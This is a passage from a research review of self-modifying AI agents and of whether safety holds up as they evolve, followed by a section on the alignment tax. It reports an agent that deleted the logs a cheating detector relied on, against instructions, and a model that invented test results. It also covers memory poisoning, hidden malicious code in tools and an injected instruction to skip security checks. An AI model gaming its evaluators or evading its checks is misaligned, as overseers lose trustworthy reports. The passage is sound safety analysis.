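Some of the gains carried over to other language models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks, beat the original agent by only 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points when tested with two Claude models. It seems to have adapted to one model, though Zhang, Hu and colleagues count both results as evidence of generality.

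### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers ran versions that lacked one of them.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0 per cent | 38.0 per cent |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7 per cent | 30.0 per cent |
| The original agent writes every modification | 39.0 per cent | 28.0 per cent |
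| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0 per cent | 14.0 per cent |

When the original agent writes every modification, the agents can still get better at their tasks, but the system doesn't get better at modifying them. The 11-point gap on SWE-bench is therefore an estimate of how much recursion contributed.

The other two versions bear on how strict a gate should be. In the SWE-bench run, the line of agents that led to the eventual winner dipped twice, in rounds 4 and 56, when a new agent scored lower than its parent. A gate that accepted only genuine improvements might have rejected both agents and so lost all their descendants. Always picking the best agent had a similar effect, lowering the score by about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot. An earlier system, SICA, also has its best agent write the next modification, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026).

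But accepting changes freely isn't enough to produce good results. The version that keeps only the latest agent accepts almost any change that works, and it made no progress on Polyglot. After a bad modification, a worse agent has to write the next one, and the system can't go back. An archive makes doubtful changes less risky to accept because earlier agents remain available. It also helps with safety, since people can trace a fault to the modification that introduced it and return to an earlier agent.

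The runs in these comparisons had the same number of rounds but different costs. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while runs without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. The full run probably cost more partly because 51.3 per cent of its agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent in the two cheaper versions, and working agents go on to more tests. These figures don't show how the cheaper versions would have done with another $12,000 each.

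### Which agents have promising descendants?

Because of these dips, a search needs a way to recognise promising agents that don't score well yet. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) compared the scores that guide the Darwin Gödel Machine with the best result among each agent's descendants. The correlation was only 0.29 on a SWE-bench sample and 0.38 on Polyglot.

Their own machine scores an agent by the percentage of tests passed by the agent and its descendants combined. Suppose agent A passed 6 of 10 tests and its descendants passed 15 of 40, while agent B passed 4 of 10 and its descendants passed 30 of 40. A did better individually, but its combined score is 42 per cent and B's is 68 per cent, so the machine will usually modify B rather than A. This measure had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best later result.

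The Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 40 to 56.7 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine started from the same agent and reached 53.3 per cent, a difference of two tasks that could easily be luck. The saving in computation is more convincing, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. The resulting agent also solved 40.1 per cent of tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, compared with 34.8 per cent for its original ancestor and 39.6 per cent for a leading human-designed agent with the same language model.

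Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that knowing exactly how well an agent's family will eventually do would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's proof-searching machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's test performance counts, that tests are repeatable and that proofs use no resources. Their actual system has only an estimate of the family's eventual performance, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its decisions. The theorem also treats the test score as the goal, so even a perfect search would be optimizing a proxy. The paper's main text doesn't address safety.

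### Improving the improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that diagnoses failures never changes, and its instructions are specific to coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this step editable as well. A hyperagent is one program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. Making the meta agent editable matters most outside programming, because getting better at a task such as writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code, as getting better at coding does.

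One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The typical run improved from 0 to 71 per cent, while an existing hand-built reviewer scored 63 per cent. The starting score of zero is misleading because the original agent gave its answers in the wrong format. Still, with the meta agent frozen, the typical run stayed at zero. A Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to the task by hand reached 59 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference from 71 per cent.

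A further experiment tested whether the system had become better at improving agents in general. The researchers froze meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, then had them improve a new task agent that graded solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. Within 50 rounds, the evolved meta agents typically raised its accuracy from 0 to 62 per cent, while the original meta agent typically made no improvement. The evolved ones had written code to track the scores of successive versions and had built a memory for lessons from earlier rounds. One entry in this memory recorded that a change had made the paper reviewer accept 94 per cent of papers and cut its accuracy from 61 to 52 per cent, and a later entry described a correction.

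This is good evidence of recursive self-improvement on a small scale, though it doesn't show that the gains keep growing. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached 64 per cent and runs that began from scratch reached 61 per cent, again not a statistically significant difference. Experience from other tasks gave the system a faster start but no clear lead at the end. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

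### A free inventor and a fixed judge

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve more sharply separates proposing changes from judging them. Language models propose changes to a program, and a human-written evaluator specific to the problem scores each version. For a list-sorting program, the evaluator might check that the output is in order and measure how long the program took. As with CompCert's validator, the result doesn't depend on where a change came from. AlphaEvolve also works on algorithms for training its own language model, so its changes can feed back into the model that proposes them.

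Klainerman argues that this kind of search can't replace scientific creativity, because people supply the objective. He asks, "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" A fixed evaluator does limit creativity, since it can't reward an idea whose value it doesn't measure. But the system can still be creative by finding surprising ways to reach the goal.

In all these systems, people decided which parts would stay fixed.

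| System | What it may change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's instructions, tools and working routine | Language models, diagnosis step, archive, choice of parents, benchmarks |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's instructions, tools and working routine | Language models, search rule, benchmarks |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the procedure that modifies it | Language models, choice of parents in the main experiments, tasks and scoring |
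| AlphaEvolve | The program it has to improve | The evaluator |

Safety was seldom the main reason for keeping parts of these systems fixed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not modify the language model because training one takes too much computation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues fixed the choice of parents so that they could measure the effect of the editable meta agent. They add that a fixed evaluation makes the experiments more stable and safer but keeps the system from being fully self-modifying. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which partly loses this protection because its evaluators evolve along with its agents.

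### High scores without the work

A side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine shows why the evaluator needs protection. The language model sometimes claimed to have run a test when it hadn't, and made up the result. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the machine to try to fix this, with a score of up to 2 that depended on a detector for invented results. In 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another reached 2 after only two modifications without solving it. That agent had removed the records that the detector relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

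The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents. They report that agents exploited the score more often without this precaution, but not how much more often. Hiding an evaluator therefore seems helpful but unreliable. The deeper fault was that the agent could edit the code that produced the evidence. If software outside the agent had recorded every tool call, the agent couldn't have removed the records.

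The main experiments also had a possible leak, because the model that diagnosed failures saw the benchmark's private tests and could have passed on hints about the answers. The researchers inspected the logs and the modifications by hand and found no sign of this. In the Hyperagents experiments, neither part of the agent had access to the final test tasks, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that agents can still exploit the score they train on.

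Pu and colleagues describe Roesner and Kohno's (2026) attack on Hyperagents, in which some benchmark tasks led the system to skip a standard security check. The meta agent turned this into a permanent instruction for the task agent. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks. Further evolution on a clean benchmark didn't remove the instruction, because skipping the check didn't lower the system's score. Pu and colleagues also cite a study by Song and colleagues in which the score used to accept updates rose while correctness by an outside measure fell, which is the kind of drift that Moser and colleagues constructed in theory.

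Both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents ran in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, with time limits and logs of every change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents. They are confident that their experiments were never unsafe, but say that scaled-up versions could be. They suggest adding a part that can halt the rest of the system and that the system can't modify. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that self-improving systems may eventually change faster than people can audit them.

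### Do the loops level off?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that self-improvement in today's AI systems consistently levels off. They suggest this is because self-improvement has a threshold similar to one John von Neumann described for machines that build other machines. In work he began in the late 1940s, von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. To cross the threshold for self-improvement, a system would need a sufficiently complete description of itself and the ability to use it to simulate and evaluate its own behaviour. The paper calls this introspection.

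Zhang, Yuan and Zhang build on Kleene's recursion theorem, but they present their claim that language models fall short as a judgement about how the models work, and the theorem doesn't prove it. Several of the earlier experiments they review concern other kinds of loop. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own answer, and the gains stop after a few rounds. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models without outside feedback often made their reasoning worse by revising it. In both cases the model revises an answer within one task and doesn't change itself. The paper also discusses model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety. This can't have held back the Darwin Gödel Machine or Hyperagents, which never retrain their language models.

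Coding agents of this kind can already read all the code they are allowed to edit, so they have a description of that part of themselves. They may still be bad at predicting what a change will do, which is the harder half of introspection. In practice, they make up for this by running the modified agent and checking its score.

The agents' runs were too short to show where improvement would end. When the original agent wrote every modification, progress on SWE-bench slowed early. The full Darwin Gödel Machine improved for longer, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether it would have kept improving after round 80. The Hyperagents runs on mathematical grading ended at similar levels whether or not they began with evolved agents, which may point to a ceiling. But when the system started from an existing hand-built grader, it raised that grader's score from 67 to 70 per cent, so any ceiling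 depended partly on the starting point.

This levelling off isn't evidence that safety was the obstacle. A frozen language model, a limited budget and a finite benchmark would hold back an unsafe system just as much. The language model was probably an important limit for the Darwin Gödel Machine, since its best agent gained 9.5 points on SWE-bench when the researchers gave it a newer model. The sandbox may also have limited the agent, but the agent still more than doubled its score.

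### Testing the price of a safety gate

The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly gained a lot from dropping the requirement to prove that each change helps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, because a tool that helps one language model may hinder another. Requiring them would probably have left the machine at 20 per cent. Requiring only a proof of safety might have reduced the gain much less, because replacing a passage of text and making several attempts at a task are both compatible with a guard that confines the agent to its project folder.

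The experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Hyperagents don't measure how much a safety gate reduces capability, because their main comparisons vary other things, such as which agent writes the modifications and which agents become parents. They show that requiring immediate improvement can reduce capability, but that is a performance requirement, not a safety requirement. The comparison between hidden and visible detectors comes closer to measuring this effect, but it only measures how often agents cheated.

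In their survey, Pu and colleagues find a similar gap in the wider literature. When researchers study systems that reuse a revised improvement procedure, they measure gains in capability more directly than whether the systems still obey their constraints. Pu and colleagues recommend paired continuations, which are two runs that start from the same version with the same budget, with total resource use recorded separately.

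The same design would work for safety gates. Researchers could copy the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive after 40 rounds and continue one copy under the current rule. In the other, they would reject any agent that failed a fixed set of safety tests. They would then test both on tasks that neither had seen. Because chance affects every run, they would need several pairs of runs. That would be expensive on SWE-bench, where testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, compared with about $5 on Polyglot.

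## Experiments on whether safety survives self-modification

A self-modifying agent can get better at its work while getting worse at refusing harmful requests, and testing only its work won't reveal the loss. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested both abilities in several existing systems. They looked for unintended harm from self-modification, which they call "misevolution", in four parts of an agent: its language model, memory, tools and workflow.

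### Gains and losses side by side

The table shows one system for each of three parts. The task scores come from tests of mathematics, bug fixing and short programming problems. The safety scores are the percentage of harmful requests that the system handled safely (first row) or refused (other rows).

| Part that changed | System | Task score | Safety at the start | Safety after self-modification | Safety after a remedy |
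|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Absolute-Zero, 7B base version | 64.8 to 74.4 | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.75 |
| Memory | SE-Agent | 46.0 to 60.0 | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Workflow | AFlow | 81.6 to 93.3 | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

In Absolute-Zero, a language model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. Shao and colleagues tested four versions on three general collections of harmful requests. After this training, all four were less safe on all three, by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points. On requests for malicious code, the refusal rates of the two versions built for programming fell from 31.3 to 0.6 per cent and from 32.5 to 5 per cent. Safety declined gradually in a separate run of 200 training steps, with a safety test after every ten.

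SEAgent, which learns to operate desktop software, also changes its language model. It chooses its training exercises based on its recent failures. Its rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent after training, with increases in eight of ten categories. In one case, it inserted a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, which it had refused to do before training.

SE-Agent is a different system, despite the name. It fixes bugs and writes down lessons for later use, and its language model never changes. After three rounds, it refused only about half of the requests for malicious code and produced the harmful code for 20.6 per cent of them, up from 0.6 per cent. But the experiment compared an agent with these lessons in its prompt to an agent with no lessons. Unrelated text of the same length might also have made the model less careful, and a third group given such text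 could have tested this.

AFlow searches for better ways to combine several calls to a language model. After 20 iterations, its best workflow made three attempts at each problem and then chose one. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step favoured detailed answers, so it could pick working malware over a harmless imitation. This preference could also greatly reduce refusals. If each attempt refuses 36.3 per cent of the time, the attempts are independent and the choosing step always picks an answer over a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do, which is 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent, of the time. The measured rate was 5.6 per cent. Three attempts at the same request are usually alike, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. Still, a system can become less safe even when the model's own tendency to refuse hasn't changed.

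To test tool safety, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first writes a tool that unpacks archives, then has to unpack an archive whose file paths may lead outside the chosen folder. Across eight language models, the second task went wrong in 56 to 76 per cent of cases. In another test, six models had to turn GitHub projects into tools. The researchers had hidden malicious code in all 371 samples, and the highest refusal rate for any model was 7.28 per cent. These results show that the agents handled tools unsafely, but not that their safety declined, because there is no earlier, safer version for comparison.

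### When memory rewards the wrong action

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 histories in which a bad action had earned high ratings. In one, a customer-service agent's records showed a success rate of 99.5 per cent for refunds and 2 per cent for explanations of company policy. When a customer asked what the exchange policy was, the agent issued a refund. None of the seven language models behaved unsafely without the histories. With them, unsafe responses in one of three runs ranged from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

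The researchers had written these histories themselves. In a more realistic version, an agent built its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. The test used only ten questions at a time, but it suggests that a single misleading success can make an agent much less safe.

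*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the memory test with 11 newer models. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses, averaged across sales, customer service, medicine and finance.

| Model | No memory | With memory | With memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 62.5 | 32.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 15 | 65 | 65 |
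| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 67.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-max | 12.5 | 72.5 | 70 |
| Grok-4 | 12.5 | 75 | 57.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 12.5 | 75 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 | 77.5 | 37.5 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | 20 | 77.5 | 67.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 12.5 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 20 | 80 | 52.5 |

Ten of the 11 models became much less safe when given misleading memories, though they gave some unsafe responses even without memory, mostly in sales. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave an unsafe response, although its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had given 23 in the earlier experiment. So not every model is susceptible to misleading memories. But a model can also avoid unsafe responses by ignoring its memory altogether, and it would then gain nothing from experience. A fair test would check whether the same model can still learn from good memories.

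Liu and colleagues also repeated the tool tests. Agents reused their own tools unsafely in 24 to 56 per cent of cases and adopted malicious projects in 82 to 95 per cent. Liu and colleagues report a rate of zero before self-modification, but their measures count only harm from stored tools or adopted projects, so an agent with neither can't score above zero.

### What the remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues trained Absolute-Zero further on 1,000 pairs of answers that differed in safety, which recovered 3.25 of the 4.5 points it had lost. For SE-Agent, they added an instruction to treat memories as references, not rules, which recovered 12.5 of the 45 points lost. For AFlow, they instructed the selection step to avoid harmful answers, which recovered 7.5 of about 31 points.

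Warnings worked better against malicious projects, raising Qwen3-235B's refusal rate from 7.28 to 69 per cent. In the later tests by Liu and colleagues, a warning cut the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted such projects from 86 to 3 per cent, but Kimi-K2's rate fell only from 88 to 87 per cent. All the projects were malicious, so the tests didn't measure how many harmless ones a warned agent would reject.

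SE-Agent's remedy is the only one whose effect on task performance was measured. The agent fixed 30 of 50 bugs both with and without the instruction. That is encouraging, but a test with 50 bugs could easily miss a drop of several percentage points. The remedy also left most of the damage in place, so the result is little evidence of how a fully effective remedy would affect performance.

All these remedies came after the systems had changed. According to Gong and colleagues, an evaluator that rewards finished tasks and overlooks permission violations may keep favouring unsafe updates, so safety checks should be part of the decision to accept an update.

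### A claimed impossibility for groups of agents

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, claim that a group of AI agents can't combine continuous self-improvement, complete isolation and lasting safety. They compare the outputs the group produces in round *t*, with probabilities *P*ₜ, to an ideal distribution π that reflects human values. Their measure of lost safety is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

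*D*(π ‖ *P*ₜ) = sum over all outputs *z* of π(*z*) · log(π(*z*)/*P*ₜ(*z*)),

which is large when the group rarely produces outputs that the ideal favours. The argument makes three assumptions:

- after the start, no new information about π reaches the agents;
- the agents train only on *N* samples of their own outputs, which they learn to imitate;
- if the samples contain nothing like a certain behaviour, that behaviour becomes less likely after training.

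The first assumption implies that the information the agents hold about π can't increase. The paper concludes that this information inevitably decays, but the theorem also allows it to stay the same, as it does when a system copies itself exactly.

The other two assumptions describe how a safe behaviour can fade. If the behaviour has probability *q*, it is missing from all *N* samples with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*. With 10,000 samples, the chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 outputs is about 37 per cent, so the behaviour may well fade. If it occurs once in 100 outputs, the chance is practically zero. The theorem therefore applies only once the group has almost stopped doing something that the ideal requires fairly often. It explains how an existing loss can get worse but doesn't show that every group will reach that stage.

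A fixed check can also prevent the loss. For example, the chess program's moves would stay legal even if it learned only from games against itself, as long as its move generator stayed fixed. Wang, Li and colleagues propose a similar remedy, a filter with hard-coded rules that removes unsafe samples before training. They don't see it as a counterexample because they regard it as external, but it needs no new information once it is in place. The argument therefore supports a reasonable warning rather than an impossibility. Agents may lose safe behaviours they rarely practise if they learn only from each other and nothing fixed checks them.

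The paper also appeals to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of a closed system can't decrease. This adds little, because the law concerns physical systems and doesn't imply that text becomes more harmful over time. The paper attributes the loss of safety to rising entropy, yet one of its proposed remedies is to make the agents' outputs more random.

In the paper's own experiment, two groups of agents based on the small model Qwen3-8B improved themselves for 20 rounds. One group changed its models' weights and the other changed only its memory. Both were tested on 50 harmful requests, each with text designed to defeat the model's safeguards. On a five-point scale, the harmfulness of the first group's responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1. The memory group became harmful more slowly but lost truthfulness faster. The agents were already far from safe under attack at the start.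 No comparison group used a filter or outside data, so those remedies remain untested and the experiment can't show that isolation caused the decline.

### Agents that learned caution from a forum

Wang, Li and colleagues also studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents developed a made-up religion called Crustafarianism and some joined a discussion about destroying human civilisation. The researchers treat Moltbook as a closed society, but Liu and colleagues found that 34 of its 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness, and concluded that people were heavily influencing the content.

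Liu and colleagues let agents use Moltbook for 48 hours and rewrite the file containing their standing instructions. They then gave one agent's rewritten file to four language models and tried 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. The number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for the weakest model, from 11 to 10 and from 7 to 4 for two others, and from 1 to 0 for the model whose agent had written the file.

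In this small test of a single file, self-modification didn't reduce safety. The researchers suspect that the agents became more careful because they had read so much about security. If so, whether agents became more or less careful depended on what they learned from. The starting instructions also affected how much the agents changed, since those that began with strict security rules mostly left their file alone.

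### Safety checks inside the loop

Few experiments have made safety a condition for accepting an update. Pu and colleagues describe one called ReSI. It considers only candidates that still answer harmless requests and follow instructions well enough compared with the original model, then picks the one with the largest gain in safety. Because every comparison is with the original, small losses of usefulness can't build up from round to round. But the four models in the experiment went through only one to three accepted rounds, and the aim was to make them safer. ReSI therefore doesn't show whether a system can keep gaining new abilities while a check on each update maintains its safety.

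Another system in the survey, SIGMA, generates tasks and scoring rules from a written description of good behaviour and trains on its own judgements. It became safer in the tests and kept its general abilities, but the experiment ran for only one round.

The clearest sign of a trade-off comes from an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which Pu and colleagues also describe. It used a web-browsing agent with a fixed language model and varied the experiences in its memory. Records of harmless completed tasks made unsafe actions more likely. Records of refusals made them less likely, but the agent also refused more legitimate requests, which a count of unsafe actions alone would not have shown.

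*SafeEvolve* (2026) proposes using completed tasks to make both an agent's model and the software around it safer. *SEABench* (2026) uses paired runs to test whether an agent's own update caused a later failure. Pu and colleagues report that these runs showed gains in task performance together with later safety failures.

In none of these experiments has a safeguard kept safety steady over many rounds while the agent continued to improve at its work. Pu and colleagues consider it an open question whether safety requirements survive when a system repeatedly revises and reuses its improvement procedure.

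### Is the decline inherent?

These results could be read as showing that self-modification inevitably erodes safety. Shao and colleagues found that safety declined in systems that changed their models, memories or workflows. Absolute-Zero became less safe even though it trained on ordinary coding tasks with no openly harmful content. No remedy fully restored the original level of safety.

The other reading is that the agents began with shallow safety training and then selected changes without regard to safety. Shao and colleagues cite research suggesting that later training can easily overwrite safety training. All the systems in their experiments optimized for task performance, so nothing stopped an update that raised the task score but weakened refusals. One would expect their results under either reading.

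A follow-up experiment slightly favours the second reading. Shao and colleagues trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions produced by the 7B coding version of Absolute-Zero. Its safety score fell from 70.5 to 52.25 per cent, whereas the usual method, which rewards correct answers, had lowered it only to 63.5. The researchers suggest that pressure to improve at the task may be a main cause. Both methods apply this pressure, but imitation lowered the score more than twice as much, so the size of the loss depends on how the system learns. The Moltbook agents and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also fit the second reading better, because an unavoidable decline should have affected them too.

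To separate the two readings, researchers could extend the comparison suggested for the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one copy of a system has a safety gate and the other doesn't. A third copy would accept random changes, as long as the agent still worked. After every round, the researchers would measure safety with tests that no gate uses and no agent can see or alter. If the decline is inherent, the copy with the safety gate should also become less safe on these tests, or its gate should end up rejecting almost every useful change. If the cause is a gate that ignores safety, the copy with the safety gate should stay safe while its task score keeps rising. The third copy would show whether change alone reduces safety or whether selecting for task scores does. Repeating the experiment with a model whose safety training is harder to overwrite would show how much the result depends on the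 starting model.

Such an experiment would need many more accepted changes than the three rounds of SE-Agent or the 20 iterations of AFlow. It should also include a version in which the agent can rewrite its improvement procedure, because the systems that Shao and colleagues tested kept theirs fixed. Absolute-Zero came closest to changing it, since the same model sets the exercises and learns from them, but its learning rule stayed the same. In the attack on Hyperagents, the procedure could change, but the score didn't measure security there either, so that result doesn't settle the question.

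## How much safety constraints cost capability and creativity

Until somebody runs such a comparison, the best figures on how much safety constraints reduce capability and creativity come from language models that don't rewrite themselves. Developers train these models to be safe and then measure what else has changed. People often infer from the results that safety constraints make models less capable and creative, although some of the losses have little to do with safety.

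### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the ability a model loses when its developers train it to behave as people want. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 study by Askell and colleagues. If *J*₀ is a model's score before safety training and *J*₁ its score afterwards, the definition in *SAVeR²* (2026) amounts to

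tax = *J*₀ − *J*₁ if the score falls, and 0 otherwise.

If a model solves 60 of 100 problems before safety training and 55 afterward, the tax is five points. This definition leaves open whether safety training always causes a loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which settles the question by definition.

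According to that survey, Lin and colleagues made the first comprehensive study of the tax. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to give the kind people prefer. After this training, models were worse at translation, reading comprehension and general questions. The best remedy was model merging, which combines the weights from before and after the training, but a small loss remained. These losses reflect more than training for safety, because people may prefer an answer for its tone or length as well as for being harmless.

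### Safety training for reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models can become safer and still reason as well. They trained three reasoning models, all built from the same ordinary model, each on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, had the same short piece of thinking before every refusal, while the other, SafeChain, had long thinking.

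The table shows the changes in percentage points. GPQA is a multiple-choice test that requires PhD-level knowledge. The last column is the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Model | Safety examples | GPQA score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | −23.2 | −59.6 |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | −7.1 | −29.6 |
| DeepSeek32B | DirectRefusal | −15.2 | −44.4 |
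| DeepSeek32B | SafeChain | −1.0 | −8.6 |
| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | −14.6 | −28.3 |
| LIMO32B | SafeChain | −8.1 | +1.0 |

The researchers also gave s1.1-32B two mathematics tests. Its average over all three tests fell from 63.4 to 56.3 per cent with SafeChain and to 32.5 per cent with DirectRefusal. The ordinary model it was built from had averaged 40.8 per cent, so DirectRefusal removed more than the training in reasoning had added.

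Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable if developers train for reasoning first and safety second. Their last row doesn't fit this well, because LIMO32B lost eight points without becoming any safer, so a gain in safety can't explain the loss. DirectRefusal may also have taught the models to think briefly about everything. Researchers could test this by training a copy on 1,000 harmless questions with equally brief thinking. If its reasoning fell just as far, the refusals wouldn't be the cause.

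DeepSeek32B lost only one point with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what DeepSeek32B would have written. But its harmful answers also fell much less than s1.1-32B's.

Several later methods try to reduce the loss. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model towards refusing and then trains it on the safe answers it writes itself. *SAVeR²* selects examples of moderate difficulty and trains with several rewards that can be checked automatically. *Mitigating Safety Tax* describes a method that freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

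*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) studies helpfulness instead of reasoning. Models trained for safety and helpfulness one after the other won only 34 to 46 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness, where the starting model would score 50. More than 30 per cent of the responses to harmful prompts got the lowest possible score for helpfulness. The paper proposes generating many responses, discarding the unsafe ones and teaching the model to prefer the best of the rest. A refusal that suggests a legal alternative would then beat a bare "no". The paper reports the best results so far on both safety and helpfulness. As with the other methods, the evidence comes from the people who propose it, but it suggests that how much helpfulness a model loses depends heavily on the training examples.

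### Does safety training make models less varied?

A model can keep its test scores and still become less creative, for example by giving nearly the same answer every time. According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), researchers widely attribute this uniformity to training driven by safety objectives. But two of the studies it cites didn't isolate the effect of those objectives. Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarize text, and Padmakumar and He compared essays people wrote with help from different models.

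*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published the result of each training stage. The study sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning.

| Version | Training after the base model | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|
| Think | Imitates reasoning by two other models, then preference training, then rewards | 38 per cent |
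| Instruct | Imitates answers from a wider range of sources, then preference training, then rewards | 34 per cent |
| RL-Zero | Rewards only | 93 per cent |

The Think version lost 62 per cent of its variety in the first stage, when it learned to imitate only two teachers. The Instruct version lost 38 per cent at that stage and another 23 per cent in preference training. The experiment shows that the choice of teachers can have a large effect on variety, but it can't show how much safety examples contributed to the loss, because none of the 13 versions was trained on safety examples alone.

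Preference training can also narrow a model's answers even when it doesn't focus on safety. *The Alignment Tax* (2026), named for this loss of variety, tested a model before and after imitation training, and again after training on 60,000 general preference pairs. The researchers asked 200 questions ten times each and grouped similar answers. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after imitation training and to 8.01 after preference training. The share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group rose from 0 to 1.5 per cent and then to 4 per cent. For another model, that share was 28.5 per cent, so the effect varies widely in size.

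*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains why this happens. Suppose a model is equally likely to give answer A or answer B, and a share *p* of people prefer A. The usual RLHF objective is then best satisfied when

(probability of A)/(probability of B) = (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/β),

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With β = 0.1, a common setting, a preference of 60 to 40 makes the model choose A about 98 per cent of the time. A and B could be two harmless synonyms. People also tend to prefer typical answers, according to research that *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites, so a model that learns their preferences perfectly will still lean towards the conventional.

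*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of safety constraints. Models played fictional characters on a four-level scale from moral paragons to villains, and their performances became less convincing as the characters became less moral. They had most trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression. The paper suggests that safety training is the cause. That is plausible, but subtle villains may also be harder to write. Testing the same model before and after safety training would help show which explanation is right.

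### Variety and useful originality

Random letters are extremely varied and almost always useless. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore counted only outputs that met a minimum standard. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and asked for 32 programs on each. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two programs counted as different if they gave different outputs. The score was

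(number of different valid programs)/(number of programs written).

Shypula and colleagues found that models with preference training repeated themselves more among valid programs than models that had only imitated examples, but scored higher overall because they wrote so many more valid ones. The score is the share of all programs that are both valid and different from one another. For example, if one model writes 32 programs and eight are valid and all different, it would score 25 per cent. If another writes 32 and 28 are valid, but only 14 of those are different, it would score 44 per cent. The models with preference training also did better on short stories, where another language model judged quality and similarity. The standard for programs was low, though, since a program can run perfectly and do nothing of interest.

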